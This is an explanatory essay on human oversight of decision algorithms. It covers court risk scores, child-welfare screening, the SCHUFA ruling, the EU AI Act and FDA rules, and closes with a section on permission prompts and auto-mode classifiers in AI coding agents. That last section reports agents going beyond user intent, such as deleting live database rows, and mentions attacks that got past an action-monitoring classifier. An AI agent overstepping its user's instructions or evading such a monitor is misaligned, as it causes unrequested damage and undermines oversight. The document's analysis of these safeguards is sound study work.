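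Alex Albright, who also studied Kentucky, found that the racial gap grew after the change. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise two reasons: judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more often, and judges overruled the recommendation for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. As a result, the judges' decisions with the tool were more unequal than either their earlier decisions or the recommendations alone. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the workers' freedom to disagree narrowed the gap that the tool alone would have produced.

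The best test of whether a score changes a judge's decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly determined whether the judge would see a risk assessment. The judge chose between a "signature bond", which releases a defendant without a deposit, and cash bail, which makes payment a condition of release. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues reported from preliminary data that the assessment had little overall effect on these decisions, with hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the assessment did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate.

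The judge may have been wise to pay little attention to the assessment, since the first analysis also suggested that the assessment's recommendations were too severe unless one gives great weight to preventing missed hearings and new crimes. But Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that the trial evaluated only one judge, and another might have responded differently. Dyevre (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that these aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

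### A recommendation as cover

An effect can be small on average but larger in close cases. In later work on Kentucky, Albright examined cases near the cutoff for a lenient recommendation. Defendants just above and just below the cutoff have almost the same risk, so the recommendation should explain most of any sudden difference in how judges treat them. Albright found that the recommendation changed decisions, and argues that it did so by shifting the blame for mistakes.

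If a judge releases somebody who then commits a violent crime, the public can see the mistake and who made it, but nobody finds out when a judge jails somebody who would have caused no trouble. A cautious judge may therefore jail defendants they privately consider safe. An official recommendation to release gives the judge some protection, because they can point to it if criticized.

A judge who wants protection from blame, unlike one with automation bias, may examine all the evidence and reach the same view of the danger as they would without the score, but decide differently because they would be blamed less for a mistake. Training judges to check the score against the case file would do little about this. Changing who has to answer for mistakes, or publishing figures on people jailed needlessly, might help.

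The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because nobody can observe a judge's motive. Some judges may instead have taken the recommendation as guidance on how much risk the state was willing to accept, and the sudden change at the cutoff could look the same under either explanation.

Fear of blame can also make people stricter. An Allegheny supervisor who overrules a mandatory label has to leave a written record, which would look bad if the child later came to harm. Supervisors may therefore follow the label partly to avoid blame, even when they doubt the score.

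### Does requiring human oversight help?

Many governments require a person to oversee official algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that these rules can do harm. The rules depend on the person catching the algorithm's errors and biases, but most research suggests people cannot do this reliably. They create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools, and they reduce the accountability of the vendors who sell the tools and the policymakers who choose them. Green would instead require agencies to show in advance that a tool is appropriate and that the planned oversight works.

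An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the first part of this argument. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

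About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" AI that used neither characteristic. The researchers told those who got the generic AI's advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs to a similarly small extent. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own account, says the professionals largely ignored the advice.

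The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, but not their existing bias by nationality. The generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. A person who rejects most of a biased tool's advice can still discriminate because of it, since a small effect on each decision adds up over many applicants.

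Most participants would have earned more money by following the AI. This may overstate the quality of its advice, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and did not test them on a separate group. Only a few euros were at stake, and the professionals never met the applicants. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would not challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well.

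### A trial in Colorado

The best reply to Green is that oversight can be worthwhile even if it is unreliable. An agency that drops its algorithm will go back to unaided staff, who also make mistakes, so staff with the tool should be compared with staff without it. Grimon and Mills made this comparison in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For roughly half of the families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care. The score summarised the family's history and did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Looking at the score was voluntary, but the teams recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

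The researchers then followed the children through hospital records. When the score was available, children had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the score had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A combined index of six signs of possible abuse and neglect also fell slightly, and the drop was just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six signs in advance, but not the way of combining them. The trial is encouraging evidence of a benefit, but another trial could easily find a smaller one or none.

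Social workers investigated about 30% of families with or without the tool, but with it they chose different families. The children they decided not to investigate had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool. The social workers did not get these results by obeying the score, since they were no more likely to investigate a high-scoring family when they could see its score.

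The teams' notes suggest how this happened. With the score available, the teams wrote more often about siblings, custody, and changes in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score saved them from piecing together the family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation. By the usual measure, the display had almost no effect on high-scoring families, but it seems to have changed who received a visit and perhaps which children got hurt. We therefore can't conclude that a monitor has no effect just because staff do not follow it.

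Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. The teams with the score did at least as well as this rule would have, even under assumptions that favoured the rule. Human oversight seems to have been useful here, although the difference between the teams and the rule could be due to chance.

This counters the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it gives little support to laws that assume they can. The county trained its staff not to decide on the score alone, designed the tool around their work and then tested it in a trial. That comes close to the evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they adopt a tool. A rule that merely requires a person to approve each decision would not ensure such training, design or testing.

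### When readers resisted

In both child-welfare offices, staff had good evidence besides the score. Allegheny workers heard the call and could open the original records, which still had the correct values for the items that the fault had turned into zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was a key reason the workers coped so well. The score also came without an explanation. If the screen had listed the faulty inputs, staff might have spotted the error, or they might have trusted the list and never opened the records.

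Independent evidence helps only if people have time to use it. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe Allegheny workers had enough time to inspect the records. In Colorado, the gains came almost entirely from complex reports, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. But teams may have discussed those reports longer because the cases were difficult, so this does not show that giving teams more time would protect more children.

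Staff also had the authority to disagree, and supervisors overruled many mandatory labels even though they had to document a reason. But people with this authority can reject good advice as well as bad. Kentucky's judges used it in a way that widened the racial gap, and the professionals in the European experiment used it partly to favour the kinds of applicants they already preferred.

None of these studies varied the evidence, time or authority at random, so nobody knows how much each one matters. Experience may matter too. The Allegheny workers who saw the wrong scores had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without it. Child-welfare offices have high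 staff turnover, so a test run soon after a tool's launch may overestimate how well staff will catch its errors ten years later.

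## Where the law separates informing from deciding

Officials in Allegheny County could truthfully say that the software only scored families and that supervisors decided which ones to investigate. Banks, hospitals and public agencies often describe their tools this way, and the description can have legal consequences. It may determine whether someone refused a loan can demand an explanation, or whether a regulator reviews a program before doctors use it.

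Courts and regulators use different tests to separate informing from deciding. The European Union's highest court looked at what banks did with a credit score. The EU AI Act's test depends mostly on what a tool is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at what data medical software uses and what it shows the doctor.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness but does not lend money itself. It uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether somebody will repay a loan, and sells the prediction to banks and other businesses as a score.

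A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. According to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms. It would not say which factors it had counted or how heavily, because it considered that a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

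OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. The authority sided with SCHUFA, so OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on EU law, whether a score could itself be a decision. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, that it could, at least where the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

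The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can contest the decision, obtain meaningful information about the logic behind it and ask for a human to intervene.

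Article 22 applied only if the score was a decision, came solely from automated processing, and significantly affected OQ. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The judges found the effect significant, relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

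An employee at the bank may well have read OQ's application before refusing it. On the court's reasoning, the score still fell under Article 22, because SCHUFA had already made the automated decision. The employee's role matters only as evidence of how far the score determined the result.

The CJEU also argued that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not use Article 22 to demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, but the bank would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

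This is a good argument for giving people in OQ's position an explanation, but lawmakers could do that without calling the score a decision. Genicot points out that American credit agencies must disclose people's scores, and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the buyers do with the scores. The judgment goes further by making SCHUFA's scoring unlawful unless an Article 22 exception applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because the relevant provision regulated the use of such scores but not their calculation.

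### How much reliance is enough?

Suppose two lenders buy the same scores from SCHUFA. One refuses every applicant below a cutoff, and the other considers the score along with the applicant's income, savings and past dealings with the lender. Under the judgment, SCHUFA would have made a decision about the first lender's applicants but perhaps not about the second's.

A practical objection to this, raised on Verfassungsblog, is that an agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know who will buy the score or how they will use it. Banks, landlords, employers and insurers all use credit scores. Genicot suggests that the law could treat every score from a credit agency as a decision, which would be easier to apply but would also cover scores that hardly affect anybody.

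"Strongly" is also vague. The judges held that refusals in almost all cases were enough, but they did not have to consider a bank that refuses 80% or 60% of low-scoring applicants. Allegheny's supervisors overruled between a fifth and a third of the mandatory labels. If a European agency used a similar label, courts might disagree about whether it largely determined who received a visit or was one factor among several. A lender could also exploit the vagueness by approving a few low-scoring applicants to show that its staff think for themselves.

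Even a precise threshold would not measure how much displaying the score changes decisions. A bank might refuse 95% of applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 70% of the same people without seeing a score, because of their debts and income, the score accounts for 25 percentage points. If it would have refused 95% of them anyway, the score has no effect on the refusal rate, although the bank appears to follow it just as closely. The court's approach is easier to apply because a bank can check in its own records how often it refuses people with low scores, whereas it would need a comparison group to estimate what it would have done without the scores.

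The CJEU ruled on the subject again in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her credit inadequate. The judges held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. This makes the SCHUFA judgment more useful to people like OQ, but does not clarify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision.

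In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that companies could more easily use automated decisions for contracts, even where a human could have made the decision. The proposal did not define "decision" either.

### The AI Act's exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to many more tools than credit scores. It lists uses of AI that lawmakers consider high-risk in eight areas, including hiring, creditworthiness, public benefits and policing. Developers can still sell systems for these uses, but they have to meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

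Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems on this list because they do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, or prepares for an assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to apply these conditions, though neither the draft nor the final version can bind the courts. The draft came out on 19 May 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

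Under the draft's account of preparatory tasks, a system that finds the legal provisions and internal guidance a benefits official might need could be exempt. It would no longer be exempt if it also evaluated the applicant's case or recommended an outcome, even if the official were free to disagree.

The European Commission applies similar reasoning to software that handles visa applications. The software can scan documents, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. But if it labels some documents as more useful than others, or hides any, it goes beyond a narrow procedural task. Software can influence a decision by directing attention, without recommending anything, as with mammograms, where marks on some spots seem to have made radiologists more likely to miss cancers elsewhere.

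The exemption for preparatory tasks may still be too generous in some cases. If the benefits office's search tool fails to find the one provision under which an applicant qualifies, the official may refuse the benefit. The tool has not evaluated the applicant, but it has contributed to an error of omission.

### Checking decisions that people have already made

The exemption for detecting deviations allows software a larger role. The software can compare a person's finished assessment with earlier ones and report the differences, and a person may then change the assessment. The Act's example is a system that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.

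The European Commission limits the exemption to software that examines an assessment after a person has completed it and does not propose a new outcome. The software should give enough information about each discrepancy for somebody to review it properly, along with the evidence behind the original assessment. A benefits agency could use the exemption for software that checks past eligibility decisions for consistency, but not for software that proposes outcomes in live cases.

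Requiring people to finish their own assessment first is sensible, but the software can still influence the outcome. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, radiologists flagged dozens of cancers before they saw the AI's marks and dismissed them afterwards. The EU's safeguard therefore depends heavily on how carefully people carry out the review that follows.

A similar problem affects software that improves completed work. The draft guidelines allow it to flag errors and contradictions, but its improvements must not change anyone's rights or legal position. If a program points out a contradiction in a decision to refuse a benefit, and the official then reverses the decision, the program has indirectly changed the applicant's legal position. The draft does not make clear whether this would count as an improvement by the software or a new decision by the official.

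### Why adding a person is not enough

According to the European Commission, a system is not exempt just because a person always makes the final decision. Whether it is on the high-risk list depends on its intended purpose, which human review does not change. For example, software for ranking job applicants has the same purpose even if a manager approves every ranking.

Human oversight is also one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If a human overseer were enough to exempt a system, a company could escape the requirement by complying with it. The person's role can help a developer show that a system's task is preparatory, for example, but requiring someone to approve the output does not make the system exempt.

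The Act also never exempts a system on the list if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their reliability, health or performance at work. Credit scoring like SCHUFA's is profiling, so an AI system that produces such a score can't be exempt, even if every bank gives the score little weight.

Developers also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. The European Commission would assess the parts together if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. This includes cases where several AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, work together towards a high-risk purpose.

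The exemption's main weakness is that developers assess their own systems. Before selling a system, they must write down their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the classification and penalize a developer that used the exemption to evade the rules, but they may have little reason to look at a system until something goes wrong.

The assessment also relies on what the developer says the system is for. In the same draft, the European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not help a developer whose advertising promotes them. This addresses dishonest descriptions but does less about honest ones that turn out to be wrong, as when a developer intends a tool to supply background information and busy staff come to treat its output as the answer.

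### The duty to address automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 mentions this danger particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, so European lawmakers evidently saw risks even in tools that cannot act.

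Awareness of automation bias may not help much, though. Skitka's training on it did not reduce errors of omission, and a warning video made little difference to radiologists. Article 14 does not itself require anyone to test whether overseers catch the system's mistakes, so Green's warning that oversight rules can create a false sense of security applies here too.

The power to disregard the output might help more if staff have the time and evidence to use it, as Allegheny's workers did. A company could comply with the wording of Article 14 by providing an override button and a training course, yet give staff only two minutes for each case. The European Commission plans further guidelines on how to meet the Act's requirements, and it could ask for more in them.

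These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the delay in preparing technical standards as one reason. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028.

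### American rules for medical software

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it, and developers may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals from that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, is not legally binding.

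Software has to meet four criteria to fall outside the definition of a device:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals and patterns from sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
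- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Much medical monitoring software fails the criterion on images and signals, whoever makes the final decision. Programs that mark suspicious spots on mammograms fail it, as does one of the FDA's examples, a program that uses the fetal heart rate and other signals to determine when to perform a caesarean. The same measurement can fall on either side of the line, depending on how often somebody takes it. A single laboratory blood glucose result is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern.

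Some sepsis software uses only information from the patient's record, so it may pass that criterion. The agency still regards the software as a device if it detects sepsis and alerts a doctor, because it gives a specific diagnosis or instruction and supports an urgent decision. A doctor who has to act quickly probably won't have time to check why the software raised the alert.

### What counts as independent review

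Two of the FDA's examples show how much depends on the information that comes with a recommendation. Both programs give doctors a ranked list of approved treatments, one for chemotherapy drugs and the other for depression treatments. The rankings are based on a database of clinical studies and the patient's diagnosis and demographic details.

The cancer program supplies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the warnings on each drug's label. The agency does not consider it a device. The depression program is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. The doctor makes the final choice in both cases.

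More generally, the agency recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested their software, including the data they used. A doctor could then notice, for example, that a program had been tested only on patients much younger than their own. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient information for the doctor.

But a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation may not do so. Few doctors have time to read several clinical studies before each prescription, even when the decision is not urgent. In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' study, explanations of the AI's suggestions did little to stop the radiologists from following wrong ones. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test their software with users, but it does not generally require evidence that doctors review the information.

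### How the FDA's view of automation bias changed

The agency's 2022 guidance discussed automation bias under the criterion on recommendations. It warned that people are more likely to accept a machine's output without considering other information if they see a single answer instead of a list of options. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, or a risk score for a particular disease, was therefore a device. The guidance also treated urgency as a reason software might fail this criterion.

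In 2026 the FDA moved its discussion of automation bias and urgency to the criterion on independent review. The guidance still describes errors of commission and omission and warns that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly, but it no longer includes the warning about single answers.

Moving urgency from one criterion to another makes little practical difference, because software has to meet all four. The 29 January version corrected two pages that had left urgency under the old criterion, but several of its examples still cite both criteria for urgent alerts.

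The agency's policy on single recommendations has changed more. Software that gives only one recommendation is still formally a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program could therefore recommend one antibiotic, or estimate a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, without the agency's review. The agency would still regulate a program that predicted a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours.

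There is a reasonable case for this change. A list can mislead if it includes options no competent doctor would choose, and developers might add such options only to avoid regulation. Doctors may also learn to pick the top option in a ranked list, in which case the other options offer little protection.

It is hard to know whether only one option is appropriate. In one of the FDA's examples, a program may show a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable, but the program will often have to estimate those probabilities itself. If it is confident but wrong, the doctor sees no alternatives when they would be most useful. Even very experienced radiologists often gave wrong answers when Dratsch and colleagues showed them a single incorrect category.

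The agency's concern about urgency is better founded, but urgent alerts do not always lead people to rely too much on software. Hospital staff have ignored many sepsis alerts, for example. When people have little time to check an output, they may follow a wrong one or dismiss a correct one. Both risks are reasons to test urgent software before doctors depend on it.

### Looking at the tool or at its readers

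The differences between these rules are easiest to see by asking what would change a tool's legal status.

| Change | Score under the SCHUFA judgment | System under the AI Act's exemption | Software under the FDA's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff start overruling the output much more often | May no longer count as a decision | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| The screen starts to show the evidence behind the output | No effect unless staff behave differently | No effect by itself | May no longer be a device |
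| The tool provides general reference material instead of assessing the case | Would probably not count as a decision | May become exempt | May no longer be a device |

A rule based on design or purpose has the advantage that developers and regulators can apply it before anyone uses the tool, whereas a bank's habits become visible only after it has refused a number of people. But design and purpose are poor guides to how people will respond. For example, judges in different Kentucky counties had the same kind of recommendations, but some followed them more often than others.

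The SCHUFA judgment takes these differences into account, but its test of strong reliance can fail to cover a tool that people mostly ignore. The professionals in the European experiment on hiring and lending largely ignored the AI's advice, so it would be hard to argue that they drew strongly on it. Yet the biased AI led them to discriminate. The AI Act would cover such a tool regardless of how often people followed it, because it profiles job and loan applicants.

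The researchers could detect this influence because some of the professionals decided without advice. A developer could run the same kind of comparison before claiming that a system does not materially influence decisions. In its draft, the European Commission asks only for a written description of the system's purpose, the condition that exempts it, and the reasons it does not profile people.

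## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A developer can also test whether the people who oversee a system catch its mistakes. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did this with its coding agent, Claude Code. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits the project's files and runs commands on the programmer's computer until the task is done. Some commands can delete data or send private files to outsiders, so the software used to ask the programmer before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began having a second AI model decide whether to approve them, partly because of the test's results.

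### Approving a command

In the older method, described in Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, the software usually pauses before the agent edits a file, runs a command or uses the network. It displays a permission prompt, which is a request for the programmer's approval. If the programmer refuses, the action does not run. Programmers can also turn off prompts for similar commands.

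A permission prompt gives the programmer control by Manheim and Homewood's definition, because the programmer can stop an action before it happens. The prompt is only a display, and it looks much the same whether the command is harmless or disastrous. The agent waits if the programmer ignores the prompt, whereas the engine kept running when a pilot ignored the engine-fire message. Waiting sounds safer, but it also gives anyone who wants the work finished a reason to click "yes".

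The effect of the display is easier to estimate here than in a hospital. If the software ran commands without asking, hardly anybody could stop one in time, so the display's effect on dangerous commands is roughly the share of them that people refuse when prompted.

Users need to understand a command to judge whether to refuse it, and many prompts make this hard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run everything in the script.

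### A dangerous command in every session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

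Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, the automated check that has since replaced most prompts. The remaining cells in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

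The testers would also have added little as a backup to auto mode. They refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed (about 5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some of the commands were apparently hard for both people and software to catch.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed about the same throughout.

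Anthropic also published figures from real use. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point turned the prompts off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

Finally, the company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

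### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and prompts make the product slower to use. The company reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest does not make its safety figures wrong, but Anthropic decided what to test and what to publish. The company does not say how many different dangerous commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, the 89% would be weak evidence about the many other ways an agent can cause damage.

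A check can also reach a high catch rate by blocking nearly everything, but auto mode probably did not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions.

The testers had less to lose than most programmers. The code was not theirs, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do lasting harm. Someone working on their own company's database might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Which influence was stronger is hard to tell, so the 13.6% is a rough guide to what happens in real projects.

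Surveys suggest that programmers are careless with real projects too. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one kind, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reading the prompts, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

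Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

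Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". If the testers in Anthropic's study were at all typical, some of those who say they read the prompts carefully read them less carefully than they think.

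The 97% approval rate is much weaker evidence of carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it checks, so by this measure it would be more careless than Anthropic's users. An approval rate is informative only if someone knows how many of the actions deserved approval, as the researchers did in the test.

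The comparison of flagged sessions is also weak because nobody assigned users to manual approval or auto mode at random. Programmers may have kept manual approval for work where mistakes do the most harm. If the safety software flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the 2.4% would be lower even with the same number of accidents. Longer sessions could bias the comparison the other way, since an agent that works for hours without interruption has more chances to do damage.

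### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Psychologists have studied lapses of this kind since the Second World War, when the armed forces worried about radar operators missing signals during long watches. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reported experiments in which people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour.

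Later researchers found that tiredness was only part of the explanation. As people learn how rare the signals are, they also become less willing to report one they are unsure about. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

The fall from 17% to 5% resembles Mackworth's result, but the task was different. Mackworth's observers could miss a jump, whereas a tester had to answer every prompt. The testers presumably stopped reading the prompts closely, as research on repeated security warnings would predict and as hospital staff with alert fatigue describe. Mackworth's observers also knew what to look for, while the testers had no particular reason to expect a dangerous command.

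Part of the fall may also come from differences between testers. Those who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have clicked quickly from the start. Tracking the same people over time, or placing the dangerous command at a random point in each session, would help to separate this from a real decline.

People refuse much more often when unwanted actions are common and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven unrequested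 ones.

The 60% and 13.6% figures are not directly comparable, because some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were things a traveller might want. For example, most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

For another group in the same experiment, a model approved eight of the actions, and participants saw prompts only for the other ten, which included all seven unrequested ones. This group approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The day was too short to cause much fatigue, but the result gives no sign that people are stricter when they see fewer prompts.

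### A model that blocks commands

Auto mode steps in where the programmer did, just before an action runs. In the version Anthropic describes, the agent can read files and edit its project without any check. Riskier steps, such as shell commands, go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is set to block uncertain cases. If the answer is to block, it reviews the action again in more depth.

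The second look reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% across 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and goes back to the user.

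A permission prompt relied on the person who read it to act. The classifier acts on the agent directly, with no person in the control loop, so it is a controller. Anthropic openly describes it as a substitute for a human approver, so nobody has to study its users to find out whether it has control.

Other companies have made the same change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which reviews actions that would take the agent outside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. In the paper's illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 720 reach that boundary. The reviewer approves 713 and refuses 7. After those refusals, the agent finds another way forward 4 times and stops to ask the user 3 times, so the user answers 3 questions instead of 720. *Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) announced a similar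 feature for the coding tool Cursor, because people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

By November 2026 auto mode was the default for new interactive sessions in the latest versions of Claude Code. One advantage of a classifier is that a company can test it, change it and test it again, whereas the company has no comparably reliable way to make all its users more attentive. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, showed Anthropic attacks that got past auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened it, auto mode missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%, and the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

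### What programmers lose without the prompts

Users know best what they meant by their instructions. Anthropic found that in most of the missed cases it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat that as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that for people who check every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Some people evidently do check, since the 52 real cases included actions that employees had refused.

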